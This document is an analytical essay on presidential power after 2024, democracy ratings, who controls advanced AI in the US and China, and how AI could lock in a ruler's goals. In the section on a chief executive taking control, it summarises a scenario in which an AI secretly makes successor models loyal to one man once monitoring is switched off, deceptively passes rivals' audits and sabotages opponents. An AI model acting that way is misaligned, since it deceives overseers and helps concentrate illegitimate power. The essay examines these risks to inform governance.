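These changes matter more because of *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. They have presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can sometimes overcome, for other official acts, and none for private ones. The immunity does not cover subordinates, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes. So a president who gives an illegal order can now dismiss many of the officials who refuse, pardon those who obey and probably avoid prosecution himself. He can't pardon anyone for state crimes, and judges can still block the order.

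### Who has stopped the president

Courts have blocked several of Trump's most important policies. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise the tariffs he had placed on imports from most of the world. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, recount that he called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs", then imposed a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different law. They describe this as circumventing the Court. But the ruling still reduced his power over tariffs, because the second law caps them at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, while the power he had claimed under the emergency law had no obvious limit.

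Four federal judges struck down President Trump's orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents, and the administration appealed. Illinois sued when Trump sent National Guard troops to Chicago over its governor's objections, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy them while the case continued. Soon afterwards, he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

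Republicans have occasionally defied Trump too. In November 2025 Congress voted almost unanimously to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump had resisted for months. He gave in shortly before the vote, and signed the bill after it passed. In December he pressed Indiana to redraw its congressional districts to help Republicans, and threatened to back challengers to state senators who refused. The state senate rejected the plan 31 to 19, with 21 Republicans voting against it.

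In most other respects the Republican Congress of 2025 let Trump do as he liked. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year and only 49 new laws, nearly all on minor matters. They write that he cancelled or redirected money Congress had approved, dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies, and met little resistance from the Senate even when he appointed people with no relevant qualifications. They also report that his administration has refused to obey some court orders. Trump is less constrained than Truman was in 1952, because he sometimes ignores lower courts and obeys the Supreme Court only grudgingly.

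The eight questions about personal power that Geddes, Wright and Frantz devised for dictatorships have mixed answers for Trump. He did not found the Republican Party, and he has no personal armed guard outside the regular forces. But he largely decides who gets high office, subject to Senate confirmation, and he has picked the party's recent chairmen, who rarely oppose him. On control of the security forces, Nord and colleagues say his administration removed people not personally loyal to him from senior posts at the Pentagon and the FBI, while officials describe the changes as a return to merit. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the country's top general, Charles Q. Brown, without a public explanation.

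In China such a dismissal usually leads to a secret investigation and often to prison, but Brown remained free, which makes it safer for his successors to refuse an illegal order. American courts and legislators have also overruled Trump many times, while no Chinese body is known to have overruled Xi in recent years.

### How experts score American democracy

Three organisations that rate democracies agree that the American one has declined since Trump returned, but they differ widely about how far.

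| Rating | Before Trump's return | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 (end of 2024) | 0.57 (end of 2025) | 24% |
| Bright Line Watch (0 to 100) | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) | 10% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 4% |

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, typically asks five or more experts on each country to score hundreds of specific features, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice, and combines their answers with a statistical model. The American score fell about three times as far in 2025 as any other country's, and the country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. Of the 25,464 yearly scores that V-Dem has for all countries since 1789, only 36 were down by more from the previous year. The largest fall was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

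V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, and even the top of that range is far below 0.75. China remains among the lowest-scoring countries in the world.

Most of the fall came from weaker checks on the president and threats to free expression. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest US score in more than a century, while its measure of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Congress lost no legal powers over that period. In 2024 a Republican House faced a Democratic president, and in 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so some of the drop in legislative constraints would probably have occurred under any president whose party controlled Congress. Unified control can't explain the whole drop, because Congress scored higher under many earlier presidents who also had it.

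V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so its American figures for 2025 still rest on the 2024 vote. This limited how far the score could fall, and it also means the index did not yet reflect the *Slaughter* ruling or the 2026 midterms.

Nord and colleagues, who work with V-Dem's data, call the speed at which Trump is dismantling American democracy unprecedented in modern times. They calculate that Viktor Orbán took about four years to do comparable damage in Hungary and Erdoğan about ten in Turkey. V-Dem's steering committee reports the same scores much more cautiously.

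*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey of 568 political scientists by Bright Line Watch, a group of their American colleagues. On average, respondents rated American democracy at 60 out of 100, close to their ratings of Mexico (60) and Poland (63) and well below Canada's (88). The American rating had fallen to a low of 53 in April 2025. Fifty-five per cent said that the country had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, while 41 per cent thought its elections were unfair and its checks weak. Only 3 per cent thought it had fair elections and strong checks. At least three-quarters saw the *Slaughter* ruling as a threat to democracy.

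Freedom House, an American research organisation, has analysts and outside advisers answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. Only a few concern checks on the executive, which is probably the main reason its score for the United States fell much less than V-Dem's. Freedom House still rates the country as free.

### Whether the experts are biased

Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, argues that these scores mostly reflect the prejudices of academics. Most American political scientists do lean left, and many dislike Trump. A rater who is equally harsh every year does not distort a comparison between two years, but if raters became harsher when Trump took office, the scores would exaggerate the fall. Liberty Nation also points out that Bright Line Watch's rating fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January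 2026. Although the raid took place abroad, it bears on whether anyone can check the president, because Congress had not authorised it.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng make a more careful version of the criticism. In 2024 they compared expert ratings of democracy around the world with objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The objective measures showed much less evidence of a global decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic as worry about democracy spread. Bright Line Watch itself corrects some of its experts' forecasts for past "excess pessimism".

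I trust these scores more for their direction than for their size. Much of what the raters describe is on the public record, including the dismissals, the pardons and the small number of laws. People with a different outlook have also noticed a decline. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that in May 2026 federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors judged the rule of law to be at its weakest in at least ten years. The political scientists' average also rose seven points from its low while Trump was still president, which would be odd if it measured only their dislike of him.

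### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Republicans had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, but Democrats took seats from them in seven states, including Texas and Kansas. By the next day Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, according to The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). In the House, Democrats had at least 228 seats, ten more than they needed for a majority, with 68 races still to be called.

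Trump called the midterm result a "giant step back in history" (CBS News, *2026 midterm election live updates*, 2026) but said he was "absolutely willing to accept" it (IBTimes Australia, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026). His acceptance is a marked change from 2020, though his own office was not at stake this time.

The result is strong evidence that American voters can still take power away from a president's party. It does not prove that the election was fair, since a ruling party can lose an election tilted in its favor, as Poland's did in 2023. Florida Republicans had redrawn the state's districts to hurt Democrats, who still won at least three of them, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

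From January 2027 Democrats can call witnesses, demand documents and refuse to confirm Trump's judges and cabinet members. NPR expects inquiries into the independence of the Justice Department and the Trump family's businesses. Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the main House oversight committee, responded to the election result with "LAWYER UP". Voters seem to want this. In a poll reported in AP's *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026), about 7 in 10 said Congress was not doing enough to check the president.

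But the new majority can't do much against Trump's will. He has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes 67 senators, as does removing him from office. Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republicans to join them, depending on the last two races. If an official ignores a congressional subpoena, Congress usually asks the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department answers to Trump. Congress also can't restore the job protections that the Court abolished in *Slaughter*, because the Court based its decision on the Constitution, not a statute.

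Congress's strongest check on the president is its control of spending. The government needs 12 spending bills every year, and Democrats can refuse to pass them unless their conditions are met. This check is weaker than it was before 2025, because Trump has shown that he will withhold money Congress has approved, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let him.

This check may also be temporary. If one party won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2028, the new president would have all the powers Trump has gained and a Congress with little wish to oppose their use. Bright Line Watch's experts, surveyed before the midterms, expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won the presidency, 67 if a Republican won without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican won with it. These are guesses by people with a record of pessimism, but the 18-point gap between the two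 Republican scenarios suggests that they expect a great deal to depend on who becomes president.

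## Who could give orders to advanced AI in each country

Whoever becomes president in 2029 will inherit the powers Trump has gained over federal officials, but companies, not those officials, build AI in the United States, and companies build it in China too. So to command an advanced AI, a president or general secretary would have to give orders through a company or take the AI from it.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which runs on servers in data centres. Anyone with access can type instructions, and the model follows them within the rules its developer trained into it. The developer can change those rules by retraining the model. Only a few employees can do that, and they are the first people who could refuse an improper order. Some developers rent most of their computers from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, which could also refuse.

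Employees used this power in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the board reinstated him. They were defending their chief executive, but staff could also use the threat to oppose one. The threat will lose its force if AI systems take over the research.

### The company chiefs

A chief executive answers to a board of directors, so his power depends largely on who chooses the directors.

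| Company | Who holds the votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders on most matters, but a trust picks most directors | The board |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the directors | The board |
| Google (part of Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
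| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with a majority | The board, which Musk can replace |

Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It borrowed from Zuckerberg's arrangement and Musk's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but divided control among more people.

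According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven could presumably outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

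The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to act through the directors it elects. In early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three trust directors and three others, and Amodei could break a tie, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust agreement is secret, so outsiders can't check who could change or dissolve the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company and could overrule the trust if the employees backed them.

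No single person controls Anthropic the way Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so the company depends less on one person's character. But its seven founders chose one another and have worked together for years, which may make them less likely than strangers to stop a colleague.

### A chief executive who takes control

Directors can dismiss a chief executive only if they find out what he is doing. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells the story of one whom nobody catches. It is set at OpenBrain, the fictional company in the group's earlier *AI 2027*.

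By July 2027 AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It tells him that it could make the next models secretly loyal to him if someone switched off part of the monitoring. In August he pretends to be investigating spies, and a few compliant employees give him the access he still needs.

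The president sets up an oversight committee later that year, but by then the AI is loyal to the chief executive and passes this loyalty on to its successor. The government then hands rival companies' computers to OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. The rivals demand an audit, but the AI deceptively passes their tests. It also quietly improves the chief executive's public image and sabotages his opponents. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election, and the chief executive governs through a powerless president.

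At the start, only the employees who gave him access could have stopped him, and they thought they were helping to catch spies. AI Futures Project therefore recommends a security system that no one person or AI fully understands. It also recommends that the AI companies use internally follow the same published rules as the AI they sell. It thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent such a takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing its own goals.

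The team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI doesn't take over. These are highly uncertain judgements about something that has never happened. Someone who thought AI had a 30 per cent chance of taking over would multiply these figures by 0.7 to get an overall range of 1.4 to 14 per cent. The chance would be higher if it included small groups as well as lone executives.

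The story assumes that developers can give an AI whatever goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions fit together badly. A chief executive who couldn't check his AI's goals would not know whether it was loyal or using him until it could turn on him. That uncertainty might deter a careful person, though not a reckless one. The story also requires one company to be well ahead, since rivals with equally good AI could expose or resist the plot.

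### What Washington can compel

A US president can try to buy a company's AI, but the company can refuse or set conditions. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders when national defence requires it. This power would probably cover a service that a developer already sells. It is less clear whether the president could order a developer to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks, because no court has settled the question.

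The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from companies. In 2023, Joe Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so a hostile Congress could weaken this power by letting it lapse.

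The American government can use export law and security clearances to hurt a company or a scientist, but it can't use them to make an engineer train a model. Export law gives the president influence over companies that earn money abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced private models overseas, but Trump's officials dropped it four months later. The government can also withdraw the security clearances that people need for secret work, as it did with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954 after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

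If those powers were not enough, a president might try to take over the company. Forethought warns that if he waited until the company was close to building AGI, the government would have to rush to set up its own project.

Once an AI runs on US military computers, orders pass from the president through the secretary of defence to commanders. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before the military can build or use them. Officers must also refuse clearly illegal orders. But the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive, and the president can dismiss those leaders.

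### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

In February 2026 Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude so that his department could use it for every lawful purpose. Claude was already running on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says the military had reportedly used it in the raid that captured Maduro. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance inside the United States. Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but turned to procurement law when the talks failed.

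In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally gives to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label let the department bar contractors from using Claude in their military work. The department made two designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

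In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on the first. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the second on 25 September by two votes to one.

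The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude would block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract. It attributed the supply chain risk designation to the failed negotiations, not to the company's public criticism. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and an earlier Republican president had nominated the dissenter.

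The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after installation, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. The firm asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

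The department has a reasonable argument, because a commander needs to know that software won't refuse a lawful task during an operation. But it could have cancelled the contract and bought AI from someone else without restricting what its contractors used. It also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which makes it harder to believe that the model was an urgent danger. The appeals court, however, considered this continued use limited.

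In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks this one has a better chance than most.

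On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the military was not using Claude for war activities. He complained that the company's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which went beyond the two uses the February talks had focused on.

After nine months, the government had punished Anthropic but had not gotten the access it wanted. The dispute shows that an American company can still refuse a president and survive. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul reports that the day before Michael's interview it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history.

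A company's refusal constrains the president less than it might seem, because he can ask another company. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. If five equally good developers each had a 50 per cent chance of refusing an order and decided independently, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. If one developer were far ahead, its refusal would matter much more, but its chief executive would then be in the position that AI Futures Project fears.

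### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it might lose the president's goodwill, though compliance might not protect a company that annoyed him in some other way.

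Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists three other leaders: Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

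The force's job is to coordinate and advise, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. Trump's announcement gave it no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. But some of its members have power over AI companies through their other jobs. The FTC can demand a company's documents and sue it, and Michael has a say in which AI the Pentagon uses. The president can dismiss all four leaders, including Ferguson since the *Slaughter* ruling. The force may therefore make it easier for Trump to direct the powers he already has, without giving anyone a new way to restrain him.

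### Party control of Chinese AI

In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted a share sale by his payments company, Ant Group, that would have been the largest in history at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi personally made the decision. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months and later gave up control of Ant. Unlike Anthropic, which was suing the US government when it sold its shares, Ma had no realistic way to challenge his government in court.

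The party can also influence companies from inside. Its charter requires a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, which build most of China's leading models, the committee usually has no formal vote, and the founders manage daily business. Shih guesses that a monitor at DeepSeek could switch off the company's AI, which would be much closer control, but nobody has confirmed this.

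The Chinese state sometimes buys a seat on a company's board. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1 per cent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok, along with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director, but ignoring him would be a great risk.

Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required security reviews of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public. The regulator could therefore know much less about a more capable model still in the laboratory than about a company's chatbot. But to obtain such a model, the government could invoke a 2017 law that requires every organisation to assist the intelligence services.

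In China, Communist Party commissions coordinate policy above the level of companies and ministries. Xi chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the same body as the country's internet regulator. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, reportedly under Ding Xuexiang, and told the science ministry to carry out the commission's decisions. Neither commission routinely publishes its discussions. If a Chinese laboratory suddenly built an AI system far more capable than its rivals' systems, outsiders would not know which commission would take charge.

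Xi's authority over military AI is clearer, because he commands the armed forces as CMC chairman. In April 2024 the armed forces broke up the branch that handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and placed its successors directly under the CMC. Reuters reported in 2025 that the military had sought systems built on DeepSeek's models in some procurement notices. Commanders and technicians could still delay or refuse an order, but the purges have left only one other CMC member who might argue with Xi before he gave it.

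Xi has treated control as part of AI policy since at least 2018, when he told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". At another Politburo session in April 2025, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, as well as self-reliance in chips and software. That July he asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. These remarks suggest that he takes both the risks of AI and wasteful investment seriously. But he hasn't said in public who could stop a dangerous project, or what he would do with an AI that gave China a decisive advantage.

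### Who would decide in a crisis

The American rules for an emergency are also unclear. Congress has passed no law specifying which official could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, and the president would have to stretch powers meant for other purposes. The Super Intelligence Force's first review includes the basic question of how federal agencies learn about AI breaches and failures. A company's chief executive and security staff might therefore make the most important decisions for several hours or days.

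In China a local official might wait for permission from above before acting. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that he had needed authorisation to release information. The party later published a speech in which Xi said he had given instructions about the virus on 7 January 2020, almost two weeks before officials publicly confirmed that it spread between people. Outsiders still don't know exactly what Xi had heard by 7 January. A similar delay could matter in an AI emergency, because an AI that was copying itself to other computers could do a great deal of damage in two weeks.

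American command of nuclear weapons offers a partial comparison, because the president alone can order their use, without the consent of Congress or the secretary of defence. Officers check that the order came from him, and at least two people must act together to launch a missile, but neither rule lets anyone block an order because they think it is unwise. Officers may refuse an illegal order, as General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told senators in 2017, but he said he didn't know exactly what would happen if they did.

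The president has not been given the same control over AI as over nuclear weapons. The government owns its nuclear warheads, while companies own the leading AI models and most of the computers that run them. The usual reason for leaving the nuclear decision to one person is that a missile could arrive within about 30 minutes, and few orders to an AI would be that urgent. But a president could use AI every day for tasks nuclear weapons can't do, such as watching opponents or drafting regulations, and each order might seem too minor for anyone to refuse. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons therefore exaggerates how much control presidents have over AI now, but understates what a president could do at home if he gained that control.

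It is less certain who could authorise a Chinese nuclear launch. The order would pass through the Central Military Commission, but China has never published the procedure or said whether Xi would need the Politburo Standing Committee's agreement. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no agreement about who should control AI.

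### If the person at the top dies or is removed

If the chief executive of an American AI company died, the board would appoint a successor, but someone else might gain control of the shareholder votes that elect the board. Meta tells investors that control of Mark Zuckerberg's shares would pass to whomever he has designated. He could therefore leave an heir power over one of the world's largest AI developers, which no American president can do with his office.

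Anthropic has planned for the departure of all its co-founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Anyone who gained control of the votes would then normally need two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the company's trust to be in charge by then, but he thinks its trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

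If Trump died or the Senate removed him, Vance would take command of the armed forces at once and could replace Hegseth, Michael and Clayton. Existing contracts and court orders would still apply, and the companies would know whose instructions were lawful. Vance would probably be better prepared than Harry Truman, who learned the full story of the atomic bomb only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president. The Super Intelligence Force will include Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

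If Xi died, the vice-president would inherit only the state presidency. The regulator could still close a company, and party committees would still meet, but the CMC and the party's commissions might have no undisputed head. If rivals had removed him, some officers might also remain loyal to him. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory could receive conflicting orders from the regulator, the security services and the army, with no independent court to decide which to obey.

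## How AI could keep one leader's preferences in force

One-man rule has never lasted for long, partly because a ruler's death causes the kind of confusion that would follow Xi's. Officials need new orders, and whoever gives them usually wants something different from what the dead ruler wanted. An AI that had learned his wishes could keep giving orders based on them. If anyone could build such an AI, the character of whoever held office at the time might matter for centuries.

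### Why personal rule has ended so far

In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin, who had died three years earlier. According to Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China's deferred succession question* (2026), this prompted Mao to purge most of his own potential heirs. The purges did not preserve Mao's programme, as Deng was China's leader by 1978 and soon began moving the economy towards markets.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), treats succession as the weak point of totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of people's lives. He asks whether the main ones fell early by luck or because such governments can't last. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on the blog Bet On It with extracts from the chapter, he points out that foreign armies ended Hitler's rule after less than 13 years. Nobody conquered the Soviet Union or China, but Stalin's successors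 killed far fewer of their own people than he had, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", because a founder's system lasts only if each new ruler is as willing to use terror as the last. But a government can't raise its future rulers in ignorance of the outside world, because the country would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Heirs who learn about other countries may lose faith in the system, as Caplan thinks Soviet party members did when they saw that Westerners were richer and happier. He therefore worries most about any technology that solves the succession problem, and about any move towards a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

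In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, one of Caplan's readers asked why successors so often lost their nerve if more repression would have kept them in power. Fear is probably part of the answer. Stalin's heirs had spent years wondering whether he would have them shot, and ending the terror made them safer. North Korea is a partial exception, since the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son and kept its controls. The country has also fallen far behind South Korea, as Caplan's argument would predict.

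Officials dilute a ruler's wishes even while he is alive, as Xi complained in January 2026. Under personalist rule, the ruler's death makes this worse because officials' power came from him rather than from their posts, which leaves them no authority of their own to carry out his wishes. *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026*, a historian's post on acoup.blog (2026), illustrates this kind of power with the novel *Dune*, in which a duke's private doctor is powerful although he runs no ministry.

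Meanwhile, ambitious people gather around possible successors. One explanation Al Majalla offers for Xi's refusal to name an heir is that Deng chose Hu Jintao so early that Hu had time to gain supporters and become a centre of power himself.

### Storing a leader's goals

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove each of these limits. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

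A ruler who wants to bind his successors today can leave only documents and recordings, and questions soon arise that these don't cover. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented last year. An AI could preserve far more of a ruler's views. If scientists learned to simulate a whole human brain, he could store a copy of his own mind. Otherwise, an AI could question him about difficult cases for years and later answer on his behalf.

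Repeated copying would not degrade the stored goals, because computers can detect and correct small errors. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of damage before the next check. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. The ruler's staff could also keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or deliberate attack could destroy them all.

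This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for faulty memory chips. But copies of one AI share any mistakes its developers made in training, so a majority vote among them would confirm those mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accordingly call the argument about storage solid, but are less sure that developers could give an AI the right goals in the first place or stop those goals from changing later.

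### AI officials who keep applying them

An AI that governs has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. Forethought's paper suggests several ways to keep those goals from changing. Officials could frequently reset AI systems to a version they had already tested. They could also have AIs that had learned little check the work of AIs that had learned a lot.

For hard questions, officials could go back to the stored original of the AI that learned the ruler's views. Suppose the ruler banned independent trade unions, and 40 years after his death some AI workers ask to bargain over their working conditions. The officials start ten fresh copies of the original and give each one the arguments in a different order. If all ten answer no, the matter is settled. If they split, the answer depends on the order of the arguments, which suggests that the ruler's views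 don't settle the question. A cautious government would then pick a harmless compromise and forbid its AIs to reconsider the question.

A ruler who feared any change in the government's values could take this caution much further by banning philosophy, or by stopping technological progress altogether, so that no new questions arose. The government could then survive for a very long time only if no rival kept developing new technology.

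The ruler's engineers would have to solve only part of the problem of making AI safe, because an AI about as capable as a person would be enough. If no competitor remained, it could be slow and expensive. Its goals could also differ somewhat from his. If each human successor kept 80 per cent of the previous ruler's programme, 64 per cent of the original would remain after two successions and 33 per cent after five. An AI that had captured 70 per cent of it and never handed over power would therefore be closer to the original from the second succession onwards.

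An AI heir would also seem to solve the succession dilemma. Courtiers could not win its favour by promising to support it early, and it would not age while waiting to take power. Al Majalla mentions that the party might create a new office for Xi as "leader above the institutions". That office would lose its purpose when Xi died, unless an AI could fill it.

### Finding opponents

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need people's cooperation, but he would still need to stop them from attacking his government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme method, in which one AI watches each person all the time. They estimate that in 2022, renting computers roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so by 2032 the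 yearly cost per person could be between $292 and $14,600. At the lowest figure, watching China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $410 billion a year.

A dominant government could probably manage with far less. It would have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to found a colony in space, but it might be able to ignore almost everything else. Dictators censor criticism today partly because it might persuade their soldiers and officials. If AI that nobody could persuade replaced them, a ruler could let people say what they liked. A free press there would therefore be little evidence that people could change their government.

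### What a lower yearly risk would do

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much these changes could matter. If the chance that someone overturns a leader's programme is h each year, the chance that it survives for t years is

S = (1 − h)^t

As an invented example, suppose that h is 7 per cent under ordinary personal rule. Of that, 3 percentage points come from the leader's death, 2 from officials who stop carrying out his wishes, 1 from opponents at home and 1 from foreign pressure.

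| What AI removes | Yearly risk | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 0.11 | 0.0007 |
| The effect of the leader's death | 4% | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| All the risks at home | 1% | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| All the risks at home and half the foreign risk | 0.5% | 0.86 | 0.61 |

If AI solves only the succession problem, the programme is therefore still more likely than not to fail within 30 years. It becomes durable only if AI also deals with officials and opponents, in which case all the remaining risk comes from abroad.

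Even if its risk of falling were only 0.5 per cent a year, a programme would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. To last much longer, it would have to keep getting more secure, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could. A ruler might first secure the programme for a few decades, then use that time to develop better ways of securing it. If the yearly risk started at 0.5 per cent and halved every 50 years, the programme would have about a 61 per cent chance of never falling.

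People who doubt that AI can do this still have reason to worry. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI would cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it would leave the risk at 7 per cent. The chance that the programme lasts a century is then about 6 per cent, more than 80 times the chance without AI. Nearly all of that 6 per cent comes from the case in which AI does cut the risk.

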